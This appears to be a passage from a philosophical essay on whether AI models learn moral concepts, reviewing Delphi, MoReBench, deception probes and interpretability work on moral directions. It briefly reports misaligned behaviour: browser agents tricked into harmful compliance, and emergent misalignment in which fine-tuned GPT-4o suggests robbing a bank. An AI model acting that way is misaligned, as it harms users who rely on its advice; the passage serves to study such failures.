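The probes for white lies, forgery, evasion and exaggeration gave very similar scores, although most people think a white lie has little in common with a forged signature. Natarajan and colleagues think these probes may share a general signal of deceptive intent. That signal could be the beginning of a general concept, or the result of training every probe on instructions to behave badly.

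### Whether there is one concept to learn

These failures suggest that the systems have not learned the concepts their makers wanted to teach. But the annotators disagreed with one another, so the systems may instead have failed because people do not share a single concept for them to learn.

Researchers draw the line between critical and conspiratorial messages in different places. Korenčić and colleagues would probably class the message "The hospitals are driving out nurses who refuse the vaccine, and the papers won't report it" as critical, because it mentions no secret group behind the policy. Under Campana Piva and colleagues' guidelines, a text is conspiratorial if it describes a plan or event that is one group's fault and harms another, so their annotators could well mark the same message as conspiratorial. A classifier trained on one collection and tested on the other would be scored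 as wrong on such messages even if it had learned its training labels perfectly.

Still, people can share a concept and disagree about how to apply it, as the abolitionists and slave owners did. Annotators may also disagree because a Telegram message is often too short to show whether its author believes in a plot, is joking, or is passing on something odd. To help separate these explanations, researchers could give annotators the same messages again a month later. If the annotators repeated their earlier answers and still disagreed with one another, they would seem to have different standards. If they often changed their minds, the messages would be a more likely cause. Campana Piva and colleagues and Bates and colleagues have released each annotator's labels, so researchers could also check whether a classifier trained on one person's labels predicts that person's labels better than other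 people's.

Any competent speaker would see that the Boeing spokesperson's truthful answer isn't deceptive and that a complaint about QAnon followers doesn't support QAnon, so disagreement among people can't excuse mistakes about these cases. The standard probe and the RoBERTa classifier made them because they had learned something other than what the labels were supposed to teach. On the discrimination account, they have the concepts only in part, and on the more demanding accounts, they probably don't have them at all.

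The second explanation is also less convincing for deception than for conspiracy theories. People can usually say what bluffs, white lies and forgeries have in common, which is an attempt to make someone believe something false. Someone who has only come across outright lies can recognise their first bluff as deception. The standard probe generalised much less well. However, it is a very simple classifier that reads one layer of Gemma, and its training labels recorded only which instruction Gemma had received, so it could miss a general concept of deception that Gemma uses elsewhere in its processing.

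## Models trained on moral judgements under test

Delphi is the clearest attempt so far to teach a machine morality from labelled examples. The Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021, and anyone could type in an act and read a verdict. It answered "it's wrong" to "killing a bear", "it's okay" to "killing a bear to save your child", and "it's bad" to "killing a bear to please your child". In *Delphi*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) reported that human judges accepted up to 92.1 per cent of its answers. GPT-3, a general-purpose language model of the time, reached 52.3 per cent without any examples and 83.9 per cent after extensive work on its prompts.

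### Where Delphi's labels came from

Delphi's training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, has 1.7 million examples, more than the number of human judgements behind them. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the 2025 journal version, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues explain that they merged existing collections of crowdworkers' judgements and then used rules to generate more examples from them. About 1.5 million examples come from one collection, Social Chemistry. A program turned the judgement "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into the statement "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and labelled it "no, it is kind". Other examples join an act to a context or turn a statement into a question.

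The crowdworkers were mostly educated white Americans, and the situations they judged also came from a narrow source. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that all the original collections took at least some of their situations from Reddit. Three relied largely or wholly on a forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly.

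Delphi is a fine-tuned version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. It had extra training on common-sense questions before any training on the Norm Bank. Delphi may have learned less from the Norm Bank's labels than their number suggests. With 0.1 per cent of the training examples, roughly 1,700, it reached an accuracy of 86.9 per cent, and the rest added 6.3 points. Much of its accuracy therefore probably came from pretraining, though a system could also score quite well by learning that helping is usually good and stealing is usually bad.

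The kind of example mattered as well as the number. Jiang and colleagues compared training on bare acts, such as "speaking", with training on a mixture that included acts in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". Training on the mixture scored 89.7 per cent, against 87.1 per cent for bare acts, even though the mixed set was a seventh of the size. This is consistent with the idea that contexts help to separate an act's wrongness from the words that usually go with it.

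The journal version gives Delphi's accuracy as 92.8 per cent. Three crowdworkers rated whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible, and the majority decided. The test situations came from the Norm Bank, so the score has the usual weakness of held-out cases. Jiang and colleagues therefore also wrote 259 new situations by adding contexts to simple acts. For instance, mowing the lawn late at night is rude, but it's okay if you live in the middle of nowhere. Whenever a context changed people's verdict for the better or the worse, Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction, and it moved by the right amount 74.5 per cent of the time.

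On the discrimination account, this is good evidence that Delphi had at least part of the concept it was supposed to learn. It is also the kind of evidence that Woodward's view of understanding requires, since Delphi's verdicts change when the facts do. The scores are now out of date. The most capable model compared with Delphi in the journal version is GPT-4, which got 79.5 per cent without examples, so the comparison doesn't show how the models of 2026 would perform.

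### Mistakes that people seldom make

Some of Delphi's mistakes suggest that it had learned something other than wrongness. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as a query that people can reason through but Delphi may get wrong. A learner has to pick up that good consequences sometimes excuse bad acts, as when someone kills a bear to save a child. It also has to learn how much good is enough, and hardly any crowdworkers will have been asked whether creating jobs excuses genocide.

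Jiang and colleagues tried to repair this with rules. Their hybrid system breaks an act into parts and collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases of the whole. It adds verdicts from ten moral rules taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", then looks for the overall verdict that best fits the others. Accuracy rose by 3.7 per cent on deliberately difficult queries and fell by 2.0 per cent on the Norm Bank.

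They see this as the second half of a plan by John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed finding out what people's morality is by collecting their judgements about many cases and looking for patterns. He later argued that ethics must also let principles correct the judgements. Delphi by itself carries out only the first half. If having the concept *wrong* includes being able to revise one's verdicts in the light of a principle, the hybrid should be more interesting than Delphi, although its principles came from its designers and not from the labels.

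Delphi also made errors about human rights. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people to make sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of these sentences overall. It rejected about 6 per cent of those describing people's social and economic position, such as "poor" and "homeless", and none of those describing gender or sexual orientation. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rejection rate fell to 0.2 per cent.

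They attribute the difference to a tension between the world as it is and the world as it ought to be. Some of the rejections may therefore be less prejudiced than they look, because Delphi may have treated "have the right" as a description of how the world treats poor people. But that would still be a conceptual mistake, because a person who understands what a right is knows that people can have one that everyone ignores.

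Delphi also labelled merely odd behaviour as wrong. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave it 16 stories about breaches of convention. People had rated such stories 0.2 on average on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. Delphi labelled 11 of the 16 "wrong", including one about a man who puts ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad. Talat and colleagues found similar confusions. Delphi's answer to "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" was "it's bad", which is true but hardly a moral criticism.

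This is partly a result of the labels themselves. Jiang and colleagues deliberately included judgements about manners as well as morals, because they accept recent work in psychology that finds no coherent line between the two. A learner that fitted these labels perfectly would have a concept closer to *what people frown on* than to *wrong*. Whether ordinary speakers have one concept or two is disputed, but they do seem to know that putting ketchup on a salad is of no concern to anyone else.

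### Whose morality Delphi learned

Fraser and colleagues reasoned that if Delphi can judge new situations, it must have learned some general principles. They tried to identify these by adapting three questionnaires that psychologists use on people. Because Delphi gives only three grades of answer (good, bad, or a matter of discretion), they reworded many of the items several times and added up the results.

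Personal autonomy counted for more than religion or community in Delphi's answers, and care and fairness counted for more than loyalty, authority and purity. Delphi agreed with every item that said everyone's welfare matters equally, and with none that allowed harm to an innocent person for the greater good. Fraser and colleagues note that this is roughly the outlook of young, liberal, well-educated Westerners, who probably supplied most of the labels. The match is based on general statistics about such groups, because nobody had surveyed the annotators' politics.

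The next stories fit this profile less well. Delphi's output was "It's ok" for diverting a runaway streetcar so that it kills one worker instead of five. It classed pushing a large man off a bridge to save the five as wrong, along with all eight of the other sacrifices tested. Many people draw the same line between diverting and pushing, so this may just be good imitation. Delphi also classed the acts as wrong in all five stories where nobody was hurt, including one about a family who ate their own dog after a car had killed it. This is harder to explain, because people whose morality centres on autonomy and harm tend not to call such acts wrong.

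The questionnaires may therefore have revealed less of a moral philosophy than Fraser and colleagues hoped. The pattern behind the model's verdicts, as with Guarini's small networks, need not be a principle that anyone would recognise.

Delphi also contradicted itself. It disagreed with the statement that acts in keeping with a society's traditions are never wrong, and also with the statement that such acts may be wrong. On the inferential account, this counts heavily against Delphi having the concept *wrong*, because someone who has it should see that at least one of these statements must be true. People also contradict themselves in questionnaires, but they can usually see the problem when someone points it out, whereas Delphi had no way to retract an answer.

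Averaging over annotators could produce contradictions even if no annotator held any. Suppose three people consider three claims:

| | Eating meat causes needless suffering | Causing needless suffering is wrong | Eating meat is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | yes | yes | yes |
| Second annotator | yes | no | no |
| Third annotator | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. A model that learned the majority's labels perfectly would do the same.

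### A poll or a verdict

Talat and colleagues think a system like Delphi would be flawed however accurate it was. At best, they argue, it reproduces what a poll of its labellers would have found when they labelled the data. They contrast this with a famous contest in which many people guessed the weight of an ox and the average came out very close. The ox had a weight that anyone could check, but morality, they say, has no such answer, so it is a category error to treat the average opinion as correct.

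The argument does not need the premise that moral questions have no correct answers, which many philosophers reject. The crowd estimated the ox's weight well because some people guessed too high and others too low, so their errors cancelled. Averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares. Talat and colleagues mention prejudice against Roma people, which the majority holds in parts of Europe. Averaging the labels of people who share that prejudice would only confirm it. The human simulator problem therefore also arises in a system that people have already built.

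Talat and colleagues also accuse Delphi's makers of confusing describing moral views with prescribing them. Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive, meaning that it predicts what certain people would say and does not prescribe what is right. Talat and colleagues reply that a program that prints "it's wrong" is prescribing, whatever its makers call it. They add that diversity among annotators helps when describing people's views but is a defect in a set of verdicts, since nobody can follow all of them when they conflict.

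The dispute is partly about what Delphi's output means. Butlin interprets it by what the makers wanted, which makes "it's wrong" a statement about what crowdworkers would say. If we instead go by what the annotators meant when they judged an act, the statement is about wrongness. Ordinary users of the website surely understood it that way, which supports Talat and colleagues' complaint even if the makers describe their own aims accurately.

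Finally, Talat and colleagues object that Delphi lacks agency. They say that people work out their morality by arguing, and that nobody can argue with Delphi or hold it responsible for a verdict. Part of this objection relies on the claim, made in papers from 2020 and 2021, that language models imitate language without understanding it. Evidence about later models has made that claim less certain. The rest is close to Brandom's reason for denying that a parrot has concepts, since Delphi produces a verdict without undertaking any commitment to defend or withdraw it.

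### Moral performance and moral competence

Much of the later research concerns general-purpose models, which learn from far more than moral labels. Some of it is very favourable. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* calls current systems "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, recent studies found that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to other people's, and even to that of the *New York Times* column the Ethicist.

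Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), who include Google DeepMind researchers, think such results show less than they seem to. Their paper in *Nature*, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The imaginary program LOOK-UP, which predicted falling times from a stored table, had only the physics equivalent of moral performance.

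A model may perform well on moral questions by imitating moral reasoning without understanding it, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. The risk is greater for language models than for people because the models have been trained on most of the moral puzzles that philosophers and psychologists have published, along with the commentary on them. A good answer to the trolley problem is therefore weak evidence that a model understands moral reasoning.

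UAB Reporter describes the proposed tests. Some would use cases that no model is likely to have encountered. One example involves artificial insemination and a family so tangled that a father becomes his own half-brother. Other tests would vary the details of a single case. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not if the lie keeps a surprise party secret, so a model's verdict should change with that detail but stay the same if the lie is moved from Monday to Tuesday or from summer to spring. Testers should also vary the wording and format, because researchers have found models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

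Like the story about Ann's roses, these tests separate features that usually occur together. Models do seem to be swayed by irrelevant details. A study by Shaw and colleagues, cited in a 2026 paper by Zhu and Lazar on the same subject, found that incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent even when the case was fairly clear. People are swayed by such details too, so a fair test would present the same variations to both.

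The test's designers also have to decide which details are morally irrelevant. Changing Monday to Tuesday should make no difference to whether a lie is wrong, but the day of the week matters a great deal to someone who thinks it wrong to work on the Sabbath. Haas and colleagues recognise this as a problem of pluralism and call for evaluations suited to particular cultures. Such a test can show that a model responds to what the test's designers consider relevant, but a model that disagreed with them for good reasons would fail.

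How much passing the test would prove depends on one's account of concepts. If having a concept means sorting cases correctly, a model that passed every variation would have the concept, not a facsimile of it. On the inferential account, passing would be strong evidence, because Haas and colleagues define competence largely in terms of which considerations support a verdict. Fodor would still ask what went on inside the model. Joshua May, a University of Alabama philosopher and co-author of the paper, does not believe that current systems have moral competence but says that future ones might.

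### Noticing what matters

Most tests of moral judgement do some of the model's reasoning for it. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, object that evaluations focus mainly on whether a model matches human judgements. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, add that the usual test stories already single out what is morally important. In one, a reviewer called Emma receives a product that is "potentially harmful to users" and must choose between criticising it publicly and staying on good terms with the company. Unlike most real situations, the story omits irrelevant details such as the weather, uses a loaded word like "harmful", and ends with the choice that matters.

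Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how much difference the editing makes. In each, six language models and some members of the public read 12 stories. They listed the morally relevant features, said how important each was and why, reached a conclusion, and said what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers two at a time, without being told which came from a machine, and picked the better one on each of the five tasks.

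From these choices the researchers estimated a score for each system, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the scores of A and B, and Kilov and colleagues set the public's score at zero. The first experiment used edited stories from published collections. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for finding the relevant features, which means judges preferred its list to a human one about 58 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14, or about 53 per cent. No model did significantly worse than people on any task.

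For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues used unpublished stories, removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. Claude's score for finding the relevant features fell to −0.35, meaning that judges preferred its list only about 41 per cent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model also did significantly worse than people at this, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well. All six models were competitive with people at explaining why the features mattered and at reaching a conclusion.

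The new stories were both unfamiliar and full of clutter, unlike the old ones, and the experiment does not show which difference caused the trouble. If it was unfamiliarity, the models may have done well at first because they had been trained on the published stories. It would therefore be hasty to conclude that this is the failure McDowell predicted for an outsider, who can reason about cruelty once someone has pointed it out but cannot spot it, although it looks like it.

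The human answers also had an advantage, because Kilov and colleagues compared the best of several human answers to each story with the first answer that each model gave. The judges were members of the public, who may have reacted to style. In the second experiment, professional philosophers did no better than anyone else on any of the tasks. This may be because philosophers are no better at these tasks, or because the judges could not recognise better answers.

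The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result is not a reliable guide to how newer ones would perform. The design is still worth keeping because it tests whether a model can recognise an unlabelled cruelty among irrelevant details, which no amount of success on tidy stories can establish. If having a concept means sorting cases correctly, this ability is most of what having the concept of cruelty requires.

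### The argument over MoReBench

A larger test, MoReBench (Chiu et al., 2025), marks a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) describes the test and disputes what it shows. MoReBench has 1,000 moral dilemmas, 500 of them public. For each dilemma, professional philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria, such as whether the answer lists the people affected. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes something a good answer avoids. A model writes an analysis of the dilemma, and a second model, the judge, answers yes or no for each criterion.

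Strong models score between about 60 and 75 per cent, and Chiu and colleagues concluded that the models' moral reasoning is still limited. Zhu and Lazar think the scores reflect how the answers were marked more than how well the models reason. Nobody has scored human analyses against the same criteria, so a score of 70 per cent could be better or worse than a person's. Without that comparison, the scores don't support the conclusion that the models' reasoning is limited.

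In their first experiment, Zhu and Lazar had each model write a marking scheme for the dilemma, as the philosophers had done, instead of analysing it. The judge then checked how much of the philosophers' scheme the model's scheme covered. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 covered 88 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89 per cent, though their ordinary analyses had scored only 68.2 and 70.9. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models know the relevant considerations but do not put all of them into one answer.

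However, much smaller models did nearly as well at this. LLaMA 3.1 8B, whose analyses scored 53.5, wrote schemes that covered 86.2 per cent. Zhu and Lazar take this to show that even small models have plenty of moral knowledge. It might also show that a long list of general points about honesty, fairness and the people affected will cover most of what a philosopher asks for in any dilemma. One could test this by marking each list against the scheme for a different dilemma. If a list still covered 80 per cent, its points would have little to do with the dilemma it was written for.

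Zhu and Lazar also counted the considerations that appeared in only one side's answers. The models had 2.26 times as many as the philosophers, even though the dilemmas were chosen to favour the philosophers. But about four fifths of the models' surplus consists of points about practical wisdom and the limits of one's knowledge, such as giving actionable steps or separating facts from assumptions, which would improve an answer to almost any question. The philosophers were slightly ahead on consequences, harms and benefits, with 917 points to 878, while deception and dignity came up far more often in the models' answers.

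Their last experiment changed the marking scheme. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include and not depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 public criteria against this rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its proposals, and together they rewrote 44 per cent of the criteria. Some of the originals had required two things at once, such as a solution that is both "suitable and humane", so an answer that discussed only one got no credit. The average score over 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 for the same analyses.

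| Model | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |

GPT-5.4's gain of 19.6 points is close to the other models' gains, which eases the worry about letting it rewrite a test that it also takes. A more serious problem is that more general criteria are easier for any model to meet. Under the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scores within a point of GPT-5.4 and above Claude Sonnet 4. Either the moral reasoning these dilemmas require is so easy that a small model has mastered it, or the rewritten criteria no longer measure the hard part. The rewriting may have removed some of what a philosopher had seen in a particular case, along with fussy detail.

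I think Zhu and Lazar show that MoReBench does not establish that models reason badly. Their evidence that models reason well is weaker, and they limit this claim to structured dilemmas in which someone has asked for a moral analysis. They say a model could do well on these dilemmas and still fail to discern what matters in a messier setting. Kilov and colleagues found problems in such settings.

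The favourable reading still matters on the inferential account. These models can list considerations for and against an act in thousands of cases, far more than the word-counting classifier or Delphi could do. This resembles the ability to give reasons that Hills requires for understanding why an act is wrong. The facsimile problem remains, because producing a plausible list of considerations is what a good imitation would do best. The models' performance also does not show that labels supplied the ability. Zhu and Lazar suggest that pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and that later training shapes how the model uses it.

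### From verdicts to actions

Neither test requires a model to act on its verdicts, so internalists can accept the most favourable reading of the results and still deny that the models have the concept *wrong*. Zhu and Lazar treat moral reasoning as only one part of moral competence, which also includes acting within moral limits.

Delphi has had some influence on what other systems do. Researchers have used it to steer agents away from harmful acts in a text-based game. Jiang and colleagues also used it to choose among sentences proposed by a story-writing model, which made the stories kinder without lowering their quality. In both cases, Delphi only filtered options that another system produced.

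A general-purpose model can both judge an act and carry it out, so a tester can compare its judgements with its behaviour. Kilov and colleagues cite research suggesting that models are better at discussing moral concepts than at applying them in decisions. In one of these studies, Kumar and colleagues found that models trained to refuse harmful requests are easy to trick into complying when they operate a web browser.

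A model may act against its own stated moral judgement for more than one reason. Suppose it writes that misleading a supplier would be wrong, and later, while ordering stock, sends the supplier a misleading message. It might be like the amoralist, who judges an act wrong but is not moved by that judgement. Or it might never have classified the message as misleading, because an order form with a box for delivery dates doesn't look like a moral dilemma. A tester could stop the model before it sends the message and ask whether anything in it would mislead the supplier. If the model answers yes and sends the message anyway, a failure to notice doesn't explain what it did.

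## Concepts a model has before the labels arrive

Delphi probably owed much of its accuracy to pretraining. Its labels could still have contributed in three quite different ways.

Labelled examples could create a concept, so that the model distinguishes wrong acts from other acts only after fine-tuning. They could also select a concept that the model already had because it helped to predict what people write, and connect it to the output. Or they could attach the word "wrong" to a proxy that the model already represented, such as somebody being upset. A model could get the same score on held-out stories in each case. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to find out what the model represents before fine-tuning and what its verdicts depend on afterwards.

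### How researchers look inside

As a language model processes a text, it keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token. Each layer changes these numbers, partly through attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens.

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the hidden states for stories about wrong acts average (3, 1), and those for harmless acts average (1, 1). The difference between them, (2, 0), is a direction. To read the direction in a new story, researchers measure how far the story's hidden state lies along it. A story at (2.8, 5) looks like one about a wrong act because 2.8 is close to 3. To remove the direction, researchers give every story the same first number and see whether the model's verdicts still differ. In steering, they add to the first number and see whether a harmless act gets a worse verdict.

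Copying activations from one prompt to another requires two prompts that differ by a word or so. For example, researchers run the model on "Mocking a crying child is", but replace one attention head's output with its output for "Comforting a crying child is". If the model's answer becomes more favourable, that head carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

Removing, adding or copying information inside a model can show that the model uses it, as the Othello experiment did. But a component that affects moral verdicts may be responding to something that moral stories share with other stories, and only comparing the two can reveal this.

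### Moral directions from ordinary text

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, reported a "moral direction" in BERT. They put verbs such as "steal" and "help" into questions like "Should I steal?" and found the direction along which BERT's representations of these questions varied most. They scored other phrases by their position along this direction. The scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the answers of 234 people online, and they separated "killing people" (−1.0) from "killing time" (0.4). But "eating meat" scored −0.6, close to "eating humans" at −0.7, even though the people online strongly favoured eating meat.

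Nobody had trained BERT to make moral judgements, but the method still relied partly on human judgement. Schramowski and colleagues picked verbs that earlier work had found to be clearly positive, neutral or negative. With verbs picked at random, the correlation with people's answers was moderate at best. The choice of verbs therefore supplied some of the information that labels usually supply. Schramowski and colleagues also say they are not trying to show that such models understand morality.

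*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides evidence about when such directions form. It used OLMo-2 1B, a small model whose makers published copies from many points early in pretraining. Six probes each learned to tell sentences about one moral concern, such as care or fairness, from matched neutral sentences. The probes were right 51 per cent of the time on the untrained model, which is no better than guessing, 73 per cent after 1,000 steps of pretraining, and 97 per cent after 5,000 steps.

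Each probe learned from the same 32 labelled pairs at every stage, so the improvement must have come from pretraining. This is a very clear case of selection, but the state the labels selected carries information about whether a sentence concerns morality. A model could have that information and still be unable to tell a wrong act from a right one, just as someone can recognise that a sentence is about law without knowing any law.

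The six directions were also somewhat similar to each other. Their average cosine similarity was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral distinctions such as tense and topic. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Reblitz-Richardson points out that the shared part may be emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones.

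*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, the January 2026 study of 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, used a closer comparison, between moral violations and breaches of social convention. It built directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity from short scenarios and tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven models without chat training, each direction separated the moral posts from the social-convention baseline. The separation was modest, between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations, even at the layer where it was largest.

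Chat training strengthened some of these directions and weakened others. The separation for care grew in Llama-3.1-8B, while all five separations shrank in Qwen2.5-7B. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and direction, adding the direction to the model's activity shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the amount added. This does not show that the model normally uses these directions to judge an act, because adding the care direction might simply make it agree with any sentence that mentions care.

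### One circuit for cruelty, bad manners and bad luck

The prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is about morality, calls for an evaluation and contains the word "morally". A component that affects the model's next word could be responding to any of these. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) designed an experiment to separate these possibilities, using pairs of short phrases in which changing one to three tokens makes one version better than the other by some standard.

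| Standard | Better / worse version |
|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Taste | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
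| None, as there is no conduct to judge | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

Five annotators rated 242 of the pairs without knowing what each pair was for. Liga and colleagues kept the 227 pairs on which at least four annotators picked the intended better version and the intended kind of standard. Of these, 80 were moral, 107 involved one of the other standards and 40 involved no conduct at all. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how far the difference was a moral matter, the annotators gave the moral pairs an average of 2.8 and the pairs with other standards an average of 0.2.

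The 14 models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had up to 14 billion parameters. Half had been instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests. Each prompt ended in "is morally" or just "is". To measure a model's verdict, Liga and colleagues added up the probabilities it gave to 14 favourable next words, such as "acceptable", and subtracted the total for 14 unfavourable ones, such as "wrong".

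Copying on an older set of moral pairs had already identified the ten attention heads in each model that looked most specialised for morality. If these heads respond to moral content, they should account for a larger share of the effect on the new moral pairs than on pairs about tents and hedges. If they serve evaluation in general, their share should be about the same on both. If they respond to the word "morally", they should contribute little when the prompt leaves it out.

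The ten heads contributed about the same share of the models' preference for the better version on moral pairs as on pairs with other standards. The ratio of the moral share to the other share was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5 per cent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Even without the word, the ten heads contributed four to five times as much as ten random ones. Removing them reduced the preference by roughly a fifth to a quarter, and by at least as much on the other standards as on morality. Liga and colleagues also tested 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a public collection of moral examples written by others. There, removing the heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39 per cent, while removing random heads reduced it by 1 to 3 per cent.

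Liga and colleagues added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads contributed as much on these pairs as on pairs about prudence or manners. Losing a raffle is bad luck and involves no wrongdoing, so the heads seem to carry an even more general distinction, closer to *good* and *bad* than to *right* and *wrong*.

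The models may still have a concept of wrongness. People may well use one general capacity to judge thefts, rude remarks and ugly murals, though psychologists have long disagreed about whether they do. A person who judges this way has the concept *wrong* if they can also tell which of their disapprovals are moral.

The models could do something like this. Liga and colleagues gave them five example sentences, then asked them to complete prompts such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is a matter of". Of the words for the five standards, each model gave the highest probability to the annotators' choice on between 81 and 92 per cent of the prompts, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The models also did more than recognise moral topics. In 23 further sets, two situations differed only in who might suffer, such as driving off without fastening your child's seat belt or your own.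 In 84 per cent of these sets, the models gave the moral words more probability for the child's seat belt or its equivalent.

This information had only a small effect on the verdicts. Liga and colleagues removed or exchanged the direction associated with moral words in eight of the smaller models. In seven of them, this lowered the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2 to 11 per cent, and affected other pairs less or not at all. The effect may be small because the prompts asked only whether something was good or bad, and mocking a child is bad by more than one standard. The distinction between wrong and unwise matters more for what follows from the verdict, such as whether the person owes anyone an apology. On the inferential account, a better test would be to ask the models about apologies and blame, and see whether removing the moral direction changes their answers.

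If a model already has a strong general state for *bad*, training it on labels meant to teach *wrong* could easily pick out that state by mistake. Suppose a developer fine-tunes such a model on stories of theft and cruelty marked "wrong" and stories of pleasant afternoons marked "not wrong". The labels fit *bad* as well as they fit *wrong*, and training may find *bad* more easily. Something like this could explain why Delphi, which was built from a different model, condemned a man for putting ketchup on his salad. A developer could make the mistake less likely by including rude, foolish, ugly and unlucky cases marked "not wrong".

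### Features that respond to a word

Liga and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which are programs that learn a large collection of directions and approximate each hidden state by adding up a few of them. Researchers call these directions features and usually name each one after the texts that activate it most strongly. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge came from this method.

A search for features that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones found dozens in every autoencoder. These features were 70 to 99 per cent as active when the harvest phrases and similar ones ended in "is morally" as they were for moral phrases, but they were almost inactive when a moral phrase ended in "is". They mostly responded to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt, whatever came before it.

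Here the researchers themselves could have given a proxy the wrong name. Someone who had compared only moral and neutral prompts would have called these "moral features", with good statistics to support the name. The models may still have better features, since the autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair. But the result is a good reason to test any "moral direction" on sentences that mention morality but aren't about it.

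The evidence about the heads is also limited. The models are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, and the phrases are short. Liga and colleagues asked the models to choose between two versions labelled A and B, so that the answer contained no evaluative word. Removing the ten heads then did more damage than removing any of the random sets, but only in about half of the models. In the others, the heads may contribute more to producing words like "good" and "wrong" than to evaluating anything.

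### Whether fine-tuning adds anything new

Fine-tuning could create new moral concepts even in a model that already had some. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked for new concepts by comparing Google's Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for both models and gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction in the original model has zero length, fine-tuning appears to have introduced it.

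The standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed specific to the chat model, but most were not new. Its training procedure penalises the length of each direction, so it may shrink a direction's length to zero for the original model even when that model uses the direction a little. It can also miss a feature that the original model represents as a combination of others. After changing the procedure, Minder and colleagues still found features that seemed specific to the chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. They add that there is no conclusive evidence for the common view that fine-tuning mainly repurposes what a model already has.

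Fine-tuning can probably add features to a model, but it is harder to say whether it adds concepts, because a new feature may use old concepts in a new way. A model that had never refused anything could already have understood the requests it later learned to refuse. Chat training also involves much more than a set of stories marked "wrong", so a small set of labels may add less.

### Bad advice about cars and plans to rob a bank

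One effect of fine-tuning seems to support selection. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They named the effect emergent misalignment. None of the training examples had a label such as "malicious" or contained anything worse than a security flaw.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), found the same effect in models trained on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice did not give answers like this. The effect also appeared when the model had no bad answers to imitate and a grader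 rewarded it for being wrong. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

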